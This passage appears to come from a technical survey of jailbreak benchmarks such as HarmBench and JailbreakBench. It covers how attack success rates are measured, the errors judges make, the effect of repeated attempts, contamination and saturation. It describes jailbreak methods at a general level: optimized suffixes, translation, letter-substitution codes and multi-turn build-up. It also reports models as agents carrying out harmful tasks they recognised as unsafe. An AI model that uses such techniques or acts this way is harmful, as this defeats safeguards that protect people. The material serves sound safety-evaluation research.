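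The formula prevents a generator from spending its whole budget on one category that yields many failures. But it measures the spread of the failures found, not of the tests tried. If a model resists a thousand prompts about data exfiltration, the formula counts that category as uncovered, as if nobody had tested it. A tester also has to report how many prompts were tried in each category to distinguish the two cases.

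### Prompt styles

Xu and colleagues define seven classes of attack, which give a rough measure of the range of prompt styles a benchmark covers. By their definitions, HarmBench's 16 text generators fall into only three classes, apart from Direct Request, which uses no jailbreak. The three classes are attacks guided by probabilities or gradients, attacks written by a language model, and attacks built on a human strategy. JailbreakBench's four baselines fall into the same three.

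The benchmarks' initial attack sets leave out the other four classes: multi-turn conversations, small rearrangements of the text, mutated templates, and attacks on specific flaws. The last class includes requests in code, in languages the model handles badly, or in ASCII art. Users can add attacks from the missing classes to either benchmark.

The number of generators also overstates the variety of test cases. Seven of HarmBench's 16 generators add a string of optimized tokens to the end of a request and differ mainly in how they search for the string, so a filter that recognizes such strings could stop all seven. An average over the 16 generators gives this one kind of test case almost half the weight.

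### Language, images and control of the model

HarmBench's criteria require a successful response to be in English or easy for an English speaker to recognize as a success, such as working malware with comments in another language. If a tester translates a request for a lemon cake recipe into Welsh and the model answers with a full recipe in Welsh, the attempt may count as a failure unless the tester translates the answer back. A low score could therefore hide a real weakness. JailbreakBench's behaviours are also in English.

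Mazeika and colleagues tested HarmBench's 110 image behaviours on four models that accept images. Attacks that used gradients to alter the picture succeeded fairly often, while placing the request in the picture as text seldom worked. Nearly half of the behaviours involve CAPTCHAs, so the image tests cover fewer kinds of harm than a reader might expect from 110 behaviours. They do not cover audio or video.

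JailbreakBench is text-only, which Chao and colleagues list as a limitation. It also bans changing the system prompt or prefilling the response (writing its opening words). This rule suits a chatbot whose owner controls both, but anyone who downloads Vicuna or Llama-2 can change either, so JailbreakBench's scores for these models do not measure what such a user could do.

### Conversations and tools

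Even PAIR and TAP start a new conversation with the target for each attempt, so neither benchmark's standard test covers a user who builds up to a request over several turns.

For the lemon cake, such a user might ask which flour to buy, then how many eggs to use, and later how hot the oven should be. No single response is a recipe, so a judge that compares each one with the behaviour could record a series of failed attacks, even though the responses together give the user everything needed to bake the cake.

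*SafeMT* (2025), a benchmark for models that accept images, compares single prompts with conversations of two to eight turns. Harmful responses generally became more common as conversations grew longer. Gemma-3 models of every size had the largest increase between a single prompt and two turns. Testing these models only with single prompts could therefore make them look safer than they are in conversation.

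Another gap involves agents, which are models that can act through tools. An agent may cause harm by deleting a file or sending a message, even if its written replies look harmless. AgentHarm, a 2025 benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, has 110 base tasks in 11 categories of harm. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), each task requires two to eight tools from a set of 104 simulated ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed about half of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak.

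The same review describes SafePro, a 2026 benchmark of 275 professional tasks, on which most models behaved unsafely about half the time or more. The models often correctly identified what was unsafe but did not act accordingly. If this holds generally, a good refusal score in chat is weak evidence that the same model will behave safely as an agent.

MT-AgentRisk, published by Li and colleagues in 2026, covers both multi-turn conversations and tool use. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to test methods for detecting harm and describes its design. The benchmark spreads each harmful task over several user turns, each permissible on its own, and gives the agent access to files, a terminal, a database and a web browser. It pairs each harmful conversation with a harmless one that uses the same tools, much like the paired requests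 in JailbreakBench.

*AgentHazard* (2026) tests for a similar pattern in an agent's own actions. Its tasks run in an isolated environment, and the harm comes only from a sequence of steps that each seem reasonable. The test records the whole sequence because a judge that saw only the last step might miss the harm. Such benchmarks complement HarmBench and JailbreakBench but cannot replace them, because the tasks differ and the scores are not comparable.

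### One generator, many configurations

Coverage also depends on how the tester sets up each generator. For PAIR, for example, the tester chooses the attacker model, its instructions, the number of streams and the limit on revisions. HarmBench fixes these choices, so each of its scores applies to one configuration of a generator.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures of what a single score leaves out. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration, or variant, with the average one:

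VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Here ASR is the share of behaviours on which a configuration succeeds. A VSM of 0 means every configuration does equally well, and a value near 1 means the best score is far above the average.

Union Coverage (UC) is the share of behaviours elicited by at least one configuration:

UC = |∪ S(v)| / |P|

S(v) is the set of behaviours on which configuration v succeeds, ∪ combines these sets over all configurations, and P is the full list of behaviours. The vertical bars mean the number of items in a set.

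Suppose one configuration succeeds on behaviours 1 to 6 in a list of ten, and another succeeds on behaviours 5 to 8. Their success rates are 60% and 40%, with a mean of 50%. The VSM is (60 − 50)/60, or 0.17, and the Union Coverage is 80%, because the two configurations together succeed on eight behaviours. A paper that reported only the better configuration would miss behaviours 7 and 8.

VSM can also change how two attacks compare. An attack with a best score of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 has a mean of 16%, while one with a best score of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 has a mean of 40%. The first may be more dangerous when an expert uses it, but the second depends less on finding the right settings.

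Readers can calculate VSM from a table of success rates, but Union Coverage requires the verdict for each behaviour, which many papers do not publish. JailbreakBench's artifacts include these verdicts, so anyone can count the behaviours, out of 100, that at least one stored attack elicited from a given model.

### PAIR with three templates

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal applied both measures to PAIR, using 100 HarmBench behaviours chosen to match the category mix of the full set of 400 text behaviours. They tested each of PAIR's three templates with one, two and three rounds of refinement, giving nine configurations. The attacker was Llama-3.1-8B and the judge was HarmBench's own. The targets were Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters.

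| Template | Mistral-7B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% | 28% | 53% | 61% |
| Logical argument | 17% | 31% | 55% | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Appeal to authority | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |

On Mistral-7B, the best template reached 69% and the mean over all nine configurations was 39.7%, which gives a VSM of (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.425. The three templates together reached 88%, so a tester who used only the best one would have missed 19 behaviours that the others elicited. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best template reached 75% and the mean was 51.6%, which gives a VSM of 0.312. The three templates together reached 93%.

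In HarmBench's first run, PAIR scored 52.5% on a Mistral 7B model. That is well inside the range of 17% to 69% that Maple, Kumar and Tapwal obtained by changing only the template and the number of rounds, though the results aren't directly comparable because HarmBench used a different attacker and all 400 text behaviours.

Much of the VSM comes from differences in the number of rounds, since a search with one round makes fewer attempts and can be expected to score lower. With three rounds for every template, the mean on Mistral-7B is 59% and the VSM falls to 0.14. On Qwen3-0.6B, the VSM falls to 0.11. The choice of template therefore matters, but less than the headline VSM values suggest.

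VSM depends heavily on which configurations the tester includes, as another experiment in the same paper shows. The experiment used bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a letter-substitution code through examples, then sends the request in that code. Its 36 configurations varied in the number of examples and the number of letters that the code changes. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration reached 81%, the mean was 15.9%, the VSM was 0.803, and together the configurations covered all 100 behaviours.

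By the paper's definitions, however, the best configuration on every target changed no letters, so the "coded" request was in plain text. For Mistral-7B, including only the six configurations that change no letters raises the mean to 65.7% and lowers the VSM to 0.19. Adding settings that rarely work can raise the VSM of any attack without changing what the attack can do. The VSM is informative only alongside a full list of the configurations and a reason for including them.

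Union Coverage has the opposite weakness, since adding configurations can raise it but never lower it. Three templates also make up to three times as many attempts as one. Some of the gain would therefore appear even if the templates had no particular strengths, although Maple, Kumar and Tapwal describe them as complementary because they succeed on different behaviours. If the templates' successes on Mistral-7B were independent, the chance that all three fail would be 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or about 7%, and the union would be 93%. The actual union is 88%, so the successes overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

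An attacker model usually writes with some randomness, so running the appeal to authority three times might also have added many behaviours, but the study didn't test this. The researchers used a single stream to separate the effect of the template from that of repeated sampling, but the union combines several attempts and so mixes the two effects again. The result does show that one run of one template misses many failures, but not whether changing the template is better than running the same one again.

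The study has other limits. Both PAIR targets are small, open models, and the study left out leading commercial models because of the cost. It used only one judge and one attacker model. With PAIR's usual 30 streams, the best template might miss fewer behaviours, leaving fewer for the other templates to add.

### When a union collects the judge's errors

An objection to Union Coverage is that it can count the judge's mistakes as well as the model's failures. A behaviour enters the union as soon as the judge passes one response, so each added configuration is another chance for an error. If the judge wrongly passes a failed response with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in m configurations is

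1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 5%, this is 14% for three configurations and 37% for nine. Even with q at 1%, it reaches 30% for the 36 configurations of bijection learning. A best or mean ASR can also contain false successes, but they don't build up as configurations are added.

For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best template left 31 behaviours unbroken, and the judge counted 19 of those as broken by at least one of the other two templates. If none of the 31 was really vulnerable to those two, a judge with a 5% error rate would still count about three as broken. Chao and colleagues measured an error rate of 26.8% for the same judge, on a set that included many harmless examples resembling harmful ones. At that rate, it would count about 14. Errors alone would therefore be unlikely to account for all 19, but they could account for most.

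The bijection results are some evidence against such a high false-positive rate. On Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 configurations had no successes, so the judge examined 4,800 responses without marking any as a success. That would be almost impossible if it wrongly marked even 1% of such responses. But many of them may have been refusals or nonsense, which are easy to reject. PAIR's attacker can soften a request until the target gives a harmless answer on the same subject, and a judge is more likely to mistake that for a success.

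Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a judge's verdict from the ideal verdict it stands in for, such as an expert's decision under the developer's policy. Union Coverage is meant to describe ideal verdicts but is calculated from the judge's. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal acknowledge earlier research on unreliable judges but do not correct their figures for errors. People could check the figures by reading the responses judged successful for the 19 added behaviours. This would take far less work than relabelling the responses to all 100 behaviours, and it would show how much of the gap between 69% and 88% is real.

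## When attack success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can differ because the judge makes errors, even when the models are equally safe or the attacks equally effective. They can also differ because they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment, and 40% survive for three years on the old one. We can learn little about the treatments from comparing these figures, however many patients took part.

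### Two conditions for a comparison

An ASR is an estimate. The quantity behind it is the probability that an attack succeeds under stated conditions. To define that quantity, Chouldechova and colleagues argue, a tester has to specify which responses count as successes, what range of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker can know and do. Two ASRs can then be compared if two conditions hold:

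- Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare.
- Measurement validity means that the procedure measures those quantities accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of coherence with a 2023 comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which Huang and colleagues reported that their own method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of behaviours and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It collected 392 responses per behaviour, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG had one response per behaviour. The 89% is therefore close to the share of behaviours on which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the share on which a single response succeeds. With 392 responses,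 even a 1% chance of success on each makes at least one success almost certain. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also judge responses to 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG tries during its search.

Validity can fail even when the two quantities match. If a judge's error rates are the same for all of a model's responses, the expected ASR is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

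Here α is the true success rate. TPR (true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable models (α = 0.5) and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The counts below follow from their figures.

| Out of 100 responses | Model A | Model B |
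|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge recognizes | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks less safe only because the judge more readily counts its responses as successful attacks. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both models, so a tester who checked only that would miss the problem.

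The requests can also undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues wrote to break companies' usage policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable. Several only ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

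Attack success rates can't be compared across categories of harm, even when the requests are well chosen. If a model complies with 60% of requests about fraud and 30% of those about malware, it may be worse at refusing harmful requests about fraud, or the fraud requests may be milder. Nobody has calibrated the categories in HarmBench or JailbreakBench for difficulty. Comparing two models within one category avoids this problem, because both receive the same requests.

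### How accurate the judges are

Chao and colleagues tested six judges before choosing one for JailbreakBench. They collected 200 responses to prompts from PAIR, GCG and the random-search attack. Three experts labelled every response, with about 95% agreement, and the majority decided the label. The researchers then added 100 harmless examples from XSTest, a collection of requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon.

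| Judge | Agreement with the experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The false negative rate is the share of real successes that a judge misses. The percentages imply that 110 of the 300 examples were harmful and 190 were not, so a judge that always answered "no jailbreak" would have agreed with the experts 63% of the time. String matching agreed with them less often. It would count a helpful answer about balloons as a jailbreak because the answer contains no stock refusal phrase.

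As judges, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 differ by one example out of 300. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B mainly because anyone can download it, whereas OpenAI can change GPT-4 at any time. They also wanted few false positives, and accepted that a cautious judge may lower every attack's score.

HarmBench's classifier wrongly recorded 51 of the 190 harmless examples as successful attacks, and Chao and colleagues report that it made noticeably many of these errors on the XSTest examples. This is probably because Mazeika and colleagues trained it to check whether a response carries out a stated behaviour, and every behaviour in HarmBench is harmful. Given the balloon question and a clear answer, it may record a success because the answer does what the request asks. This is an error under HarmBench's criteria, which exclude harmless responses, but the classifier seldom encounters harmless requests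 in its own benchmark. JailbreakBench's instructions for Llama-3-70B cover this case explicitly.

Suppose 40 of the 51 errors were on XSTest examples. The classifier would then have wrongly counted 11 of the 90 failed jailbreaks as successes, or 12%, which is close to Llama-3-70B's overall rate. The 26.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the classifier errs in an ordinary HarmBench run.

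Mazeika and colleagues obtained a very different ranking on their own labelled responses. Their classifier agreed with people 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 and 69.9% for string matching. It did better on standard behaviours (94.5%) than on contextual ones (90.5%). They also tested judges on three unusual kinds of response: a refusal followed by the forbidden content, a random harmless paragraph, and an answer to a different harmful request. Many judges from earlier papers handled these badly.

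GPT-4, given the same judging instructions, scored about the same in both teams' tests, while HarmBench's classifier fell 15 points from one to the other. The classifier that Yu and colleagues trained for GPTFUZZER fell further, from 96% on their own responses to 75.4% on HarmBench's. In all three tests, the team's preferred judge came first on the team's own examples. A judge trained for one kind of response should be good at it, so this need not mean the tests were unfair. But an accuracy figure applies only to responses like those in the test, and a new attack may produce a different kind.

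### Response length and decoding

In the HarmBench team's test with string matching, the number of tokens a model writes shifted the ASR by up to 30%, and longer responses had lower rates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that extra text at the end of a harmful answer can hardly make it harmless, so the shift probably reflects errors by the judge. For example, a model may give the whole lemon cake recipe and then apologize for it. String matching records a failure if the apology contains a phrase from the list of refusals, but a success if the test cuts the response off before the apology.

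An accurate judge should produce the opposite pattern, because a longer response has more room for forbidden content. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens on the history of lemon cake before giving the recipe. With JailbreakBench's default limit of 150 tokens, the judge receives only the history and records a failure. With HarmBench's limit of 512, it also receives the recipe. Mazeika and colleagues chose 512 so that their scores would have levelled off by that length.

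Each benchmark applies the same token limit to every model, which removes the most obvious distortion from comparisons within that benchmark, but others remain. For example, a model that writes long introductions will look safer under a 150-token limit than one that answers immediately, even if both would eventually give the harmful instructions.

Chao and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, results differed by at most one to three percentage points between running a model locally and using a cloud service. But many programs add randomness by default. Ollama, a program for running open models locally, sets the temperature to 0.8. A temperature of zero would mean greedy decoding, and higher values make less likely words more common.

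### More attempts, higher scores

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 0.01 and K at 90, the most queries that PAIR makes by default, that chance is about 60%. PAIR's attempts aren't independent, because it revises its prompts, so this is not a prediction of its score. But an attack with 90 attempts can score 60% while one with a single attempt scores 1%, even if their prompts are equally good.

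The formula also assumes that every request has the same p. When p varies between requests, the average success rate of a single attempt is not enough to predict the success rate after repeated attempts. In an invented example with 100 requests, one model always complies with 20 of them and never with the other 80, while a second model complies with each request 20% of the time. Both have a one-attempt ASR of 20%. After 49 attempts per request, the first model's ASR is still 20% and the second's is almost 100%.

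Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated Huang's experiment on Llama 2 with 100 requests, drawing 49 responses to every request at each of the 49 decoding settings. The success rate of a single response stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with the temperature. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave a small chance to many that would otherwise have failed, and 49 attempts were often enough for one of them to succeed. Most of the increase came from combining random settings with many attempts, whereas Huang's team had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable.

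An attack scored on the best of many attempts should therefore be compared with the plain request given the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's own study reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they still raise doubts about how much the more elaborate jailbreaks add, especially as Chu's team compared them with a single attempt at the plain request.

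Papers sometimes use the same name for different metrics. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of behaviours on which at least one variant of an attack works, which amounts to Union Coverage. The GPTFUZZER paper uses it for the success rate of the single best template, which amounts to the best configuration's ASR. On the same results, the first figure can never be lower than the second.

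### Eight attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much these choices affect a ranking. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests from AdvBench. They then applied three judges: keyword matching, a classifier from Huang's team, and the language model Qwen3-30B with written instructions from an earlier evaluation method called StrongREJECT. Those instructions lead to a score between 0 and 1:

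z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the response is. A score above 0.5 counts as a success. A lemon cake recipe with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 5/8, or 0.63, and counts as a success, while a vague description with s = 2 and c = 3 scores 3/8, or 0.38, and does not.

The table gives the share of the 150 combinations of request and model on which each attack succeeded.

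| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (a science-fiction template) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

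Translation ranks first under keyword matching and last with Qwen3-30B as the judge. The attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and the answers back into English. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as successes, although they give the user nothing new.

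PAP moves the other way, from seventh to first. Part of its lead may be an artifact, since Qwen3-30B also wrote PAP's prompts. None of the judges is consistently the strictest. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, and Qwen3-30B counted slightly more than keyword matching did for the last attack in the table. Disagreement alone can't show which judge is wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues had not checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy against independent human labels.

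A second experiment, on Vicuna with Qwen3-30B as the judge, changed the number of attempts for two of the attacks. Rewriting has the target model rephrase the request over several rounds. Its original version ran five separate searches.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches, up to 25 responses) |
| Revised settings | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search, up to five responses) |

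Rewriting's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than the other attack's under the original settings and 50 points lower under the revised ones. Its drop can't be attributed entirely to the smaller number of responses, because the revision also cut its starting points from five to one. The revision also didn't equalize the compute used by the two attacks, since rewriting needs extra calls to rephrase and assess its prompts. The experiment shows that the ranking of the two attacks depends on the settings, but it doesn't show which attack is better.

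The formula for repeated attempts overestimates DeepInception's gain. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would bring the ASR to 85%, but it rose only to 66%. The gap may be partly noise, but a gap like this would be expected if some requests are much harder than others.

In the third experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, without any jailbreak, at Ollama's default temperature. With one response per request, none of the three judges had recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, keyword matching recorded at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3-30B for 50%. Some responses were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

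A judge with a false positive rate of 0.7% could produce that 50% by itself over 100 attempts, if its errors were independent. One of the researchers therefore read the responses and estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. That estimate is informal, but it suggests that most of the successes under Qwen3-30B were real, and that a single refusal from Llama 2 was weak evidence that it would always refuse.

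Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that any of these differences is statistically significant. They ran the full experiment only once, and a rate of around 60% on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The largest gaps, such as 96.0% versus 2.7%, far exceed this margin, but the smaller differences in the middle of the table could easily change with another set of requests.

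### Which problems the two benchmarks solve

HarmBench and JailbreakBench remove several of these distortions by making the same choice for everyone.

| Source of distortion | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | One fixed list | One fixed list |
| Response length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Decoding | Greedy | Greedy |
| Final judge | Its own classifier, with a separate judge for the search | Llama-3-70B, which submitted attacks may not use |
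| Number of attempts | Fixed for each generator, but different between generators | Up to the attacker, with queries and tokens reported where they can be counted |
| Published accuracy of the judge | By type of behaviour | Over all 300 test examples |

The largest remaining obstacle to conceptual coherence is that attacks make different numbers of attempts. Both benchmarks judge a single response to each final prompt, but an attack may have tried dozens of prompts before choosing that one. JailbreakBench reports how many queries each attack used but does not equalize the number, so readers cannot tell how PAIR would have done with as many queries as GCG. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success rates at several query budgets, which would answer that question.

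Small differences in code can also change the ASR. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, varying details that papers often leave out, such as conversation format and numerical precision. Among reasonable setups that included a system prompt, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, counting a behaviour as broken if any step of the search succeeded. In another experiment, on Llama 2, mishandling a single space before the target text reduced GCG's success rate by 28%.

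HarmBench's fixed implementations prevent such differences between research groups, but a mistake in the code affects every group that uses it. Beyer and colleagues report that the code often fails to remove special tokens that an ordinary user could not type. This mistake may help an attack more on one model than on another, because models use different special tokens.

Neither benchmark is large enough to reliably distinguish attacks with similar success rates. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours, so its uncertainty is greater. GCG's 11-point lead over PAIR on Vicuna could be chance if the researchers had run the two attacks on separate sets of behaviours. They used the same set, so a reader can compare the attacks more precisely by counting the behaviours in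 the artifacts on which only one of them succeeded.

### Why identical settings are not enough

The comparison of models A and B failed even though it used the same judge and settings for both. Chouldechova and colleagues give several reasons to expect a judge's errors to differ between models in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed the random-search attack, noticed that both of their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for a successful attack. They rarely saw this error on other models.

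In the same research, the choice of judge changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge gave the attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. At least one of the judges must therefore treat the two models differently, and using either judge alone would not have revealed this.

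Judges' errors can also vary between attacks. Mei and colleagues found that common judges tend to accept answers in which the model has invented useless content. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks built from strings of odd tokens produce more of these answers by confusing the model. If so, judges would wrongly count more successes for these attacks than for attacks in ordinary prose, even with identical settings.

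Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and attack, then correcting the scores. When the error rates are known, rearranging the earlier formula gives the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For model A, TPR is 0.76 and FPR is 0.16, so α is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, or 0.5. For model B, TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.30, so α is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which is also 0.5. The two models have the same α even though their observed rates, 0.46 and 0.60, differ.

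The correction can fail if the error rates were measured on responses unlike those being scored, as JailbreakBench's figures show. On the 300 test examples, the Llama-3-70B judge had an FPR of 11.6% and a TPR of 94.5%. At that FPR, it should have recorded about 12 false successes for PAIR on Llama-2 even if every attempt had failed. It recorded none, so the formula would give an impossible true rate of −14%. The judge must make far fewer errors on Llama-2's responses, many of which are probably plain refusals, than on the more difficult test examples.

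People would therefore have to label a sample of responses for every combination of model and attack. The samples can't be very small, because with 50 failed attacks and a measured FPR of 10%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. JailbreakBench's artifacts already include the responses to label.

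## How the benchmarks age and how they are updated

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both date from early 2024, and most of the models in their first results are now outdated. To stay useful, a benchmark must let testers add new models, generators, behaviours and judges, and its scores must still separate safer models from less safe ones. Being able to add a model doesn't guarantee that its score will be informative. For example, a tester might add a 2026 model to HarmBench, run the 2024 attacks on it, and get a score near zero, the same as for other recent models.

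### Patched prompts

Developers patch a jailbreak by training the model to refuse it or by adding a filter that blocks it. JailbreakBench is meant to help them do this. According to its website, the stored prompts "can expedite safety training for future models". Each prompt therefore becomes less useful as a test once developers have used it this way.

The evidence that developers do this is indirect. The fixed templates' success rate fell sharply between two versions of GPT-3.5, and JailbreakBench's popular template failed on three of four models. Both results suggest that developers do this, but only their training records could confirm it.

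If a developer patches a model by training it on one stored prompt for the lemon cake, a reworded prompt may still work. If the model learns to refuse the whole template, the plum jam prompt that uses the same template fails too. Training on the behaviour may protect the lemon cake recipe against many templates but leave recipes that aren't on the list unprotected. In each case, the benchmark score can improve by more than the model's safety does.

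### Test items in the training data

Contamination means that test items have entered a model's training data, often because the developer collected them from the web. Unlike patching, it can be accidental. HarmBench's test cases have been public since February 2024, so any training data that includes later web text may contain them.

Training on a capability test, such as a mathematics exam, will probably raise a model's score because the training data includes the answers. The effect of training on a jailbreak test is harder to predict. A list of harmful requests doesn't by itself train a model to refuse them, and JailbreakBench's artifacts include responses that comply, so training on the raw files might make a model less safe. The score would improve if the training text paired the requests with refusals, or if the model learned to recognize the test.

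Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) write in *SSP-Bench* that contamination of public safety tests is "increasingly plausible" as the tests age, a weaker claim than that it has happened. For HarmBench and JailbreakBench, contamination is inferred from the dates.

Testers can check for contamination by writing new behaviours of the same kind and comparing a model's scores on the two lists. Suppose a model complies with 2 of 100 public behaviours and 12 of 100 new ones. It may have learned the public list, or the new requests may be harder to refuse. To tell which, the tester can give both lists to a model released before the public list existed. If that model shows a similar gap, the new requests are probably just harder to refuse.

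### Scores that bunch together

Saturation is the third problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and their scores are close to the highest observed. If the best models are tied but still have room to improve, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

They measure saturation with an index based on the five best models:

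S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models, n is the number of test items, and SE estimates the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. S approaches 1 when the difference is small compared with that uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call S high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

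If the best model responds safely to 98% of 100 behaviours and the fifth-best to 94%, SE is 0.087, R is 0.46 and S is 0.81, which is high saturation. With 400 behaviours and the same scores, S falls to 0.66, which is moderate. JailbreakBench's short list is therefore a disadvantage once models approach a perfect score.

The formula divides by √n, where the usual standard error would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. Dividing by n instead lowers S in the first example from 0.81 to 0.12, which is low. When they made this change across their benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding how many are saturated.

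In the main version of the analysis, 29 of 60 text benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% for those over five years old. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the factors together.

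Most of the 60 benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning, coding and factual knowledge, so these figures can't simply be applied to jailbreak tests. Unlike a fixed set of mathematics problems, a jailbreak benchmark can distinguish between models again if someone adds a stronger attack. Jailbreak scores can also cluster near zero, when an outdated template fails on nearly every model, or near 100%, when a very strong attack succeeds on nearly every one.

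Deniz and colleagues report some direct evidence that safety tests are saturated, with average scores of 97.5% on one widely used collection and at least 99% on another. They also wrote new harmful prompts and tested Google's Gemma-3 models on them. The smallest model responded safely 93.8% of the time and the largest 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points on the existing tests. The gap is wider partly because their method favours prompts on which models disagree.

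An old test and a new one can disagree for reasons other than age. Across 24 models, the safety rankings from the average of nine existing tests and from the new prompts were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.016 (1 would mean identical rankings). Two of the nine tests measured offensive language in a model's output rather than refusal of harmful requests, and removing them raised the correlation to 0.670. The old average failed mostly because it combined two different measures, a flaw it would have had when it was first published.

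### How each benchmark takes in new material

Testers can extend HarmBench by changing its code. According to Mazeika and colleagues' instructions, a tester can add an openly available model by adding an entry to a settings file, and most generators will then run on it unchanged. AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP need further settings for each new model. A new generator goes in its own folder and has to follow a common interface. Because the code is open, testers can also add behaviours to their own copies, but they are then no longer scoring models on the standard list.

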